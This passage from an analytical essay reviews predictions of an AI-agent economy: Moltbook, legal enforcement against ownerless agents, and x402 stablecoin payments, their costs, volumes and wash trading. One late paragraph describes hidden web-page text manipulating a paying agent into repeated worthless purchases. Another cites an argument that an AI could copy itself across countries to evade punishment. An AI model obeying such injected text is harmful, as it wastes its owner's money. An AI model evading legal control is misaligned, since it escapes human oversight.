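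The point about physical space doesn't fit well with the rest of Cowen's prediction, because he expected AIs to have money, and an AI with money could pay people to do physical tasks for it. In 2026, he and Pearson note that an agent could pay a person to buy hardware for it or to open an account in the person's own name.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had already worried about an economy of this kind in his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. An automated fund then buys its shares, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Every step is profitable, but the business ends up serving nobody. In his simplest version, one firm turns steel into mining robots,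 another uses mining robots to dig up steel, and the two trade forever.

Alexander then offers a counterargument to his own position. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on, so the whole chain should ultimately serve human wants. He still worries that if each of a hundred layers serves the one below it slightly badly, the last may be doing something nobody wants. He also imagines a philanthropist setting up an automated charity for mathematical research, much like Cowen's maths bot, and reasons that it would have only as much influence as its share of the money. By that reasoning, an AI economy of one percent of GDP is not much of a threat, but it could become one if it grows as Cowen expects.

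For Alexander, the most hopeful outcome was that such companies might set up a rule of law among themselves. Cowen more or less assumes they will. But Alexander wasn't sure that their law would protect people, and Cowen doesn't settle this in his column, since his arbitrators hear only cases between parties that agreed to arbitration. Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before such an economy had time to form.

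### Moltbook

In early 2026 the public could see a large number of AI agents in one place, a social network called Moltbook. Fortune (2026) explained that it works much like Reddit, except that only AI agents may post and people may only watch. Some of the agents seemed to discuss a secret language, which caused alarm.

Cowen was calmer in a February column for the Free Press, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook* (2026). He relied on measurements by the AI writer Rohit Krishnan, who found that the agents kept returning to the same few subjects and repeating one another with small variations. A small share of them did much of the talking. Cowen expected more networks like Moltbook during 2026, including some created by bots. One might be for sharing music, such as a Renaissance choral tune sung in Guarani.

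In *MoltBook Is A Warning*, Kantrowitz (2026) listed "concocting crypto schemes" among the agents' activities, along with founding a religion and trying to date each other, but he judged that they were mostly playing roles. Their talk about crypto doesn't show that they would accept it as payment for work such as a translation.

People were also running the agents. Alexander's *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, traces one to an Indonesian man who uses it to make videos about mathematics and to remind his family to pray. Another bot wrote to Cowen looking for work, which delighted him, but its owner apologized and explained what had happened. A bot with an owner like this could also be paid through that owner. Moltbook therefore supports the idea that agents will gather and talk in large numbers, but gives little support to the idea that they will run their own economy.

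### Who enforces the rules

Seven weeks after Cowen, Hayes described much the same institutions. But while Cowen's bots use crypto because banks won't accept them as customers, Hayes's use it because no state can punish them. He argued that an AI could copy itself across many computers and countries, so threats of force wouldn't deter it and it would have no reason to obey the law. Nobody should therefore lend to an AI, in his view, unless code can enforce the debt.

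His example is PoetAI, which writes poems for a fee. It sells 20% of its tokens to investors and keeps the rest, and 75% of its profits go to token holders. It can't change these terms unless holders of 95% of the tokens agree. Later it borrows Bitcoin to learn to write novels, putting up some of its own tokens as collateral. All its income and spending pass through a public blockchain, so lenders can check the accounts at any time. If PoetAI misses a payment, a smart contract sends the collateral to the lenders.

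Hayes's account of enforcement is more complete than Cowen's, and the collection would be automatic. But the lenders would collect tokens that are claims on PoetAI's future profits, and PoetAI is most likely to default when it has none. If the business fails altogether, Hayes promises lenders the proceeds from selling its data, but a blockchain can't make a program hand over files stored somewhere else. He insists that all the business must happen on the blockchain, although PoetAI's poems, data and computers are all outside it.

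His premise that states are powerless is also too strong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains how the A-corp from *How to Count AIs* would give the law leverage over AIs. An AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and if it keeps its computing and capital in a registered A-corp, the authorities can confiscate them. They can also make it very hard for PoetAI to rent a server, even if they cannot jail it.

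Hadfield and Koh agree with Cowen that agents will need their own institutions, including digital ones that can decide disputes. They also note that merchants' private arrangements did much to support trade before modern regulation existed, which lends some support to Cowen's idea of arbitrators. But they think agents will need identity and registration first, as companies must register before they can sue or be sued. Either a human or company would answer for everything a registered agent does, or the law would make the agent itself a person, with assets that a court or "comparable digital institution" could seize. Cowen's ownerless bots would be possible only under the second option, and only if they had assets to seize.

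Cowen had doubts about purely private law. He told Patel that anarchy survives only if the parties collude enough to keep order, and that payment networks are well placed to do this because they can expel anyone who won't cooperate. This suggests that the other bots' payment systems could shut out the seller with the empty wallet. The same power would let them fix prices or exclude honest rivals. Patel objected that crypto exchanges had already become centralised. Cowen agreed but expected new coins to limit the problem.

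He had also dismissed the fear that an AI could read the whole legal code and threaten everyone with penalties, saying the courts are so slow that the wait would be 70 or 700 years. Such delays are also a decent argument for letting bots settle small disputes outside the courts.

By 2026 Cowen gave human law a much larger role. In a February episode of the podcast EconTalk (Hoover Institution, 2026), he said AIs would probably write better laws for AIs than people could, but "I don't think we'll let them do it". He expected more work for lawyers. In their August essay, he and Pearson explored what would happen if untethered agents had to register and put up capital, though they stressed that this was a thought experiment, not a recommendation. Under such a rule, courts could take the capital of an agent that did harm, suppliers of computing would refuse unregistered agents, and anyone who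 dealt with one might become liable for its conduct.

They see a paradox in this, because an agent would need money to pay for its registration and would usually have earned that money outside the law. They still expect most agents to register, because wealth held outside the law is partly "trapped", meaning that its holder can't use it to buy property or enforce a contract. In 2023 Cowen had expected bots to provide property and contract enforcement for themselves. Broughel replied that such rules would work on agents that depend on lawful suppliers, which may well be most of them. An agent with its own hardware and a wallet full of crypto would remain largely out of reach.

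## Payment systems for AI agents since 2025 and how much they are used

When Cowen wrote his column, few sellers were equipped to accept cryptocurrency from bots automatically. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it.

### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent sends an ordinary web request for a weather forecast to a data service that charges two cents. The server answers with the code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, the address to pay and the coins it accepts. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* recounts that engineers reserved this code in 1997, but that fixed card fees made such small payments uneconomic and websites came to rely on advertising instead.

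The agent's wallet then signs a permission to move exactly two cents of the stablecoin USDC from its address to the seller's, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, or "gas". The seller then sends the forecast. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) points out that the agent needs no account with the seller and no human approval. The whole exchange takes about a second.

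In September 2025 Coinbase linked x402 to Google's new Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a user give an agent signed authority to spend. Alex Tabarrok responded by calling crypto the money for AI, as he had in 2024. AP2 is weak evidence for that claim because it deals with the user's permission and also works with cards. Coinbase launched its wallets for agents in February 2026, and a month later the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo released a competing standard, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP).

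Visa and Mastercard built products for delegated payments, in which an agent pays with its owner's card credentials. American Express promised to stand behind delegated purchases by registered agents, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale*.

The companies backing card payments for agents and those backing stablecoin payments overlap a good deal. Visa contributed to MPP, and when a foundation for x402 launched in July 2026, its 40 members included Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. Visa expects agents to use cards for purchases such as flights and subscriptions, and stablecoins for the tiny purchases that one program makes from another.

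### What a two-cent payment costs

That division of labour is based on cost, whereas Cowen's argument was about access to banks. Most people who use x402 don't seem to lack that access. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes a developer who puts stablecoins into a bot's wallet as an allowance. Such a developer could presumably get a card. The growth of x402 is therefore weak evidence about Cowen's ownerless bots, and if it supports the case for crypto, it does so because of the fees.

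Card processors in the United States commonly charge 30 cents plus 2.9% of the payment. At that rate, the fee on a 31-cent payment is nearly 31 cents, which matches the figure for Stripe in bitfinance's *Your Software Is About to Start Paying Its Own Bills* (2026). The fee on a forecast sold for two cents would be fifteen times the price.

Estimates of the cost of a blockchain payment differ. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report from the crypto trading firm Keyrock, puts it at 0.01 cents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, sampled the gas fees that facilitators paid on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started, and arrived at two estimates of about 0.10 and 0.26 cents. These are better evidence because they are based on fees actually paid, but they exclude anything the facilitator charges for its service.

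| Ways to pay $20 for a thousand forecasts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A thousand separate card payments | $300 |
| One combined card payment | $0.88 |
| A thousand separate x402 payments | $1.05 to $2.60 |
| One combined stablecoin transfer | less than a third of a cent |

The usual comparison, in which cards cost at least a hundred times as much as crypto, therefore holds only if the seller charges the card separately for each forecast. A seller who bills once for a thousand forecasts, or takes $20 in advance and deducts two cents for each, pays less in card fees than a thousand crypto transfers would cost in gas. On Harvey's lower figure, the thousand transfers would cost ten cents, making crypto cheaper by 78 cents on a $20 purchase.

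Monthly billing would suit the busiest buyer on the Base blockchain, which makes many tiny payments to the same seller. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, reported in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) that this wallet had paid one seller 13.2 million times in 52 days, at about $0.007 each, or roughly $1,800 a day. Bitquery estimates that transaction fees (gas) equal a fifth of a typical payment on Base, which for this wallet means about $300 a day. A single daily card charge would cost about $52 in fees.

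Combined billing works less well for an agent that buys one answer from each of a thousand sellers and never uses them again. Each seller would have to open an account for two cents' worth of business, or an intermediary would have to collect from the agent and pay them all. Separate stablecoin payments have an advantage in this case. Stablecoin companies also combine payments when they can. MPP, for example, has "sessions" in which the agent approves a spending limit at the start and then pays call by call without a blockchain transaction each time, according to Dune.

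### How much agents buy

In a report commissioned by Visa, the data firm Artemis counted $15.0 million in 109.6 million x402 payments between May 2025 and 21 April 2026, after removing the tests and self-dealing it could identify. The average payment was about 14 cents, although Visa's own summary puts it at a fraction of a cent. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports a total of $19 million from the same partnership and adds that roughly 4,000 wallets accounted for about 90% of the spending.

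In October 2026 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis published a larger count. Grigera Naón reports that x402 payments on Base had risen from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million, and that over 87% of them were for less than ten cents. But payments above a dollar made up 95% of the value on Base by June, according to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026).

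Even the most generous totals for payments by AI agents are small. Keyrock counted $73 million over a year. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) compared that with the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes annually, which is about 200,000 times as much.

It is also hard to tell how much of this activity is trade. A day after the Chainalysis figures came out, PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warned that genuinely autonomous commerce is harder to establish than the headline counts suggest. An x402 payment looks like any other signed USDC transfer on the blockchain, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes. The record does not identify who controls the two wallets.

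Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026, and traced the money before and after each one. In 21% of the payments, which made up 54% of the value, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a completely closed loop. Another 64% of payments passed between wallets that the researchers could link, usually because the same source had funded them. Only 15% reached anyone outside such a group.

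Three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. An operator called lnpay used a slower method. Its funder put in $10,000 and gave $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own address. About 98% of the money received there went back to the funder. Public rankings list services by number of payments, and facilitators cover the gas fees, so an operator can get a high rank at almost no cost. Payments dropped sharply when the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, but several big operators wound down in the same weeks, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

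They put the genuine part between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that outsiders demonstrably paid to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure is the amount they couldn't prove to be fictitious, and it is generous because it includes all the payments within linked groups. Those payments could still be genuine, since a platform that holds wallets for thousands of real customers and funds them from one account would look much like lnpay from outside.

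*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) estimates how much of the trade comes from AI. TRM Labs, the blockchain analysis firm where Hodge works, found 198.9 million payments totaling $52.7 million on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Of that, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. The test assumes that an agent buys from different services at varying prices, while a simple script pays the same price repeatedly. An agent that does one job and always buys from the same service would count as a script, so the true share could be higher.

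A real market seems to exist, but it is very small. Bitquery's headline figure of $2.6 billion for August 2026 is mostly people moving USDC between blockchains, which uses the same kind of signature as a payment to a seller. The median seller on Base received $2.50 that month. About 1,300 sellers received ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading in August.

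Agents buy more ordinary things than Cowen imagined. FintecDaily reports that the largest category in the Chainalysis data is model inference (answers from another AI model), followed by data and search. Grigera Naón also lists computing power and tools that check code for security flaws. This pattern is recent. Hodge found that much of the volume in late 2025 came from speculation, a good part of it apparently from people minting joke coins.

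Few figures exist for agents that pay by card. Visa (2025) announced in December that agents had completed "hundreds" of transactions with its partners. That is far fewer than the 138 million, but card purchases are much larger. Three hundred purchases averaging $100 would total $30,000. Hodge estimates that identifiable agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402.

### Dollars on a blockchain

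Cowen named Bitcoin and Ether as the assets bots would start with, but nearly everyone on x402 pays in USDC. The most widely cited figure is 98.8%, which *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) takes from press material by Circle, the issuer of USDC. Circle's *Beyond agentic payments* gives 98.6% and credits Keyrock, which partnered with Coinbase on its report. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Circle (2026) reported that USDC made up 99.3% of x402 volume. Circle has an interest in these numbers, but Hodge's independent count is higher, at 99.6% of the value.

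This dominance comes partly from x402's design. An x402 payment on Base relies on a signed permission that is a feature of the USDC contract, and Bitcoin has no equivalent. A count of x402 payments would also miss agents that paid in Bitcoin by another route, such as the Bitcoin version of MPP built by the company Lightspark, but there is no sign that many developers chose such a route.

Facilitators pay gas fees on Base in ether, but agents never need to hold any. The largest facilitator used about 4.5 ether in August.

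The record supports Cowen's broad claim, since stablecoins are crypto, but not his choice of coins. That choice matters to his argument because he wanted money that works for a bot the financial system won't serve. USDC's value depends on reserves that Circle holds within that system, largely US government securities, as Bloomberg's *Circle Surges the Most Since IPO After Results Top Estimates* (2026) explains. Circle can also freeze USDC at any address, whereas nobody can freeze Bitcoin in a bot's own wallet. TFTC, which supports Bitcoin, complains that agents now rely on two companies, Circle for the coin and Coinbase for the blockchain.

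The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to back their coins fully with cash, short-term government debt and similar assets, and forbids them to pay holders interest. Issuers must also follow anti-money-laundering laws and be able to freeze or block coins when lawfully ordered to. These rules make stablecoins safer for a company that wants to give its agents money to spend, but worse for an ownerless bot hiding from the authorities. Harvey notes that neither the Act nor the European Union's rules on crypto and AI address payments between autonomous machines.

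### Weak demand, lost money and manipulated agents

Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (March 2026) described Circle and Stripe as building for "a world that doesn’t exist yet". Monthly x402 volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to Artemis data cited in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*. Harvey, who is optimistic about the long run, concedes that the machine economy "just isn’t doing commerce yet".

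Some of that fall came from speculators leaving, which does not hurt anyone selling forecasts. Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that he expects exponential growth as more sellers join and attract more buyers. The Chainalysis report also found that developers now start using wallets sooner. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of active wallets got a second deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71%. These figures are encouraging but ambiguous, because an operator who funds a few hundred wallets to pay himself would also top them up regularly and start spending from them at once.

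A seller can also take the two cents and send no forecast, and the blockchain will still show a valid payment. The buyer then has to ask the seller for the money back or use one of the refund and escrow add-ons that *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites. The builders' best reply is that the agent loses only two cents and can buy from another seller.

For larger sums, Coinbase has an escrow system that holds the buyer's money until the merchant collects it. In August 2026 Bitquery counted 70 refunds there against 168,413 completed payments. Bitquery interprets this as a sign that buyers are satisfied, but it could equally mean that refunds are hard to get. Cards don't solve the problem of refunds either, because their dispute rules assume that a person placed one clear order. Visa admits that nobody has an established way to reverse thousands of purchases an hour made through a chain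 of agents.

A manipulated agent is a more serious problem, because its losses can add up even when each payment is small. A web page can contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for an instruction, such as one to buy the same worthless file repeatedly. An agent that pays two cents three times a second spends $20 in under six minutes. Hodge points out that such payments are too small to trigger the usual checks on large transfers and too numerous for checks designed for human shoppers.

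Developers of these payment systems have added limits on agents. Circle sells wallets with spending policies, Coinbase has put guardrails on its agents, and AP2 records what the owner authorized. A spending limit caps the loss, but an agent can still waste everything up to that limit. Asking a person to approve each purchase would prevent more of the waste, but CryptoSlate notes that the approval can cost more than the payment. Harvey thinks agents probably shouldn't have unsupervised access to a user's money until they stop making things up.

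Some sellers don't want AI agents as customers, and being able to pay doesn't help an agent if the seller wants to know whom it is working for. In October 2026, Daodu reported in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents that could already pay in stablecoins, and asked whether better identity checks might change the companies' minds.
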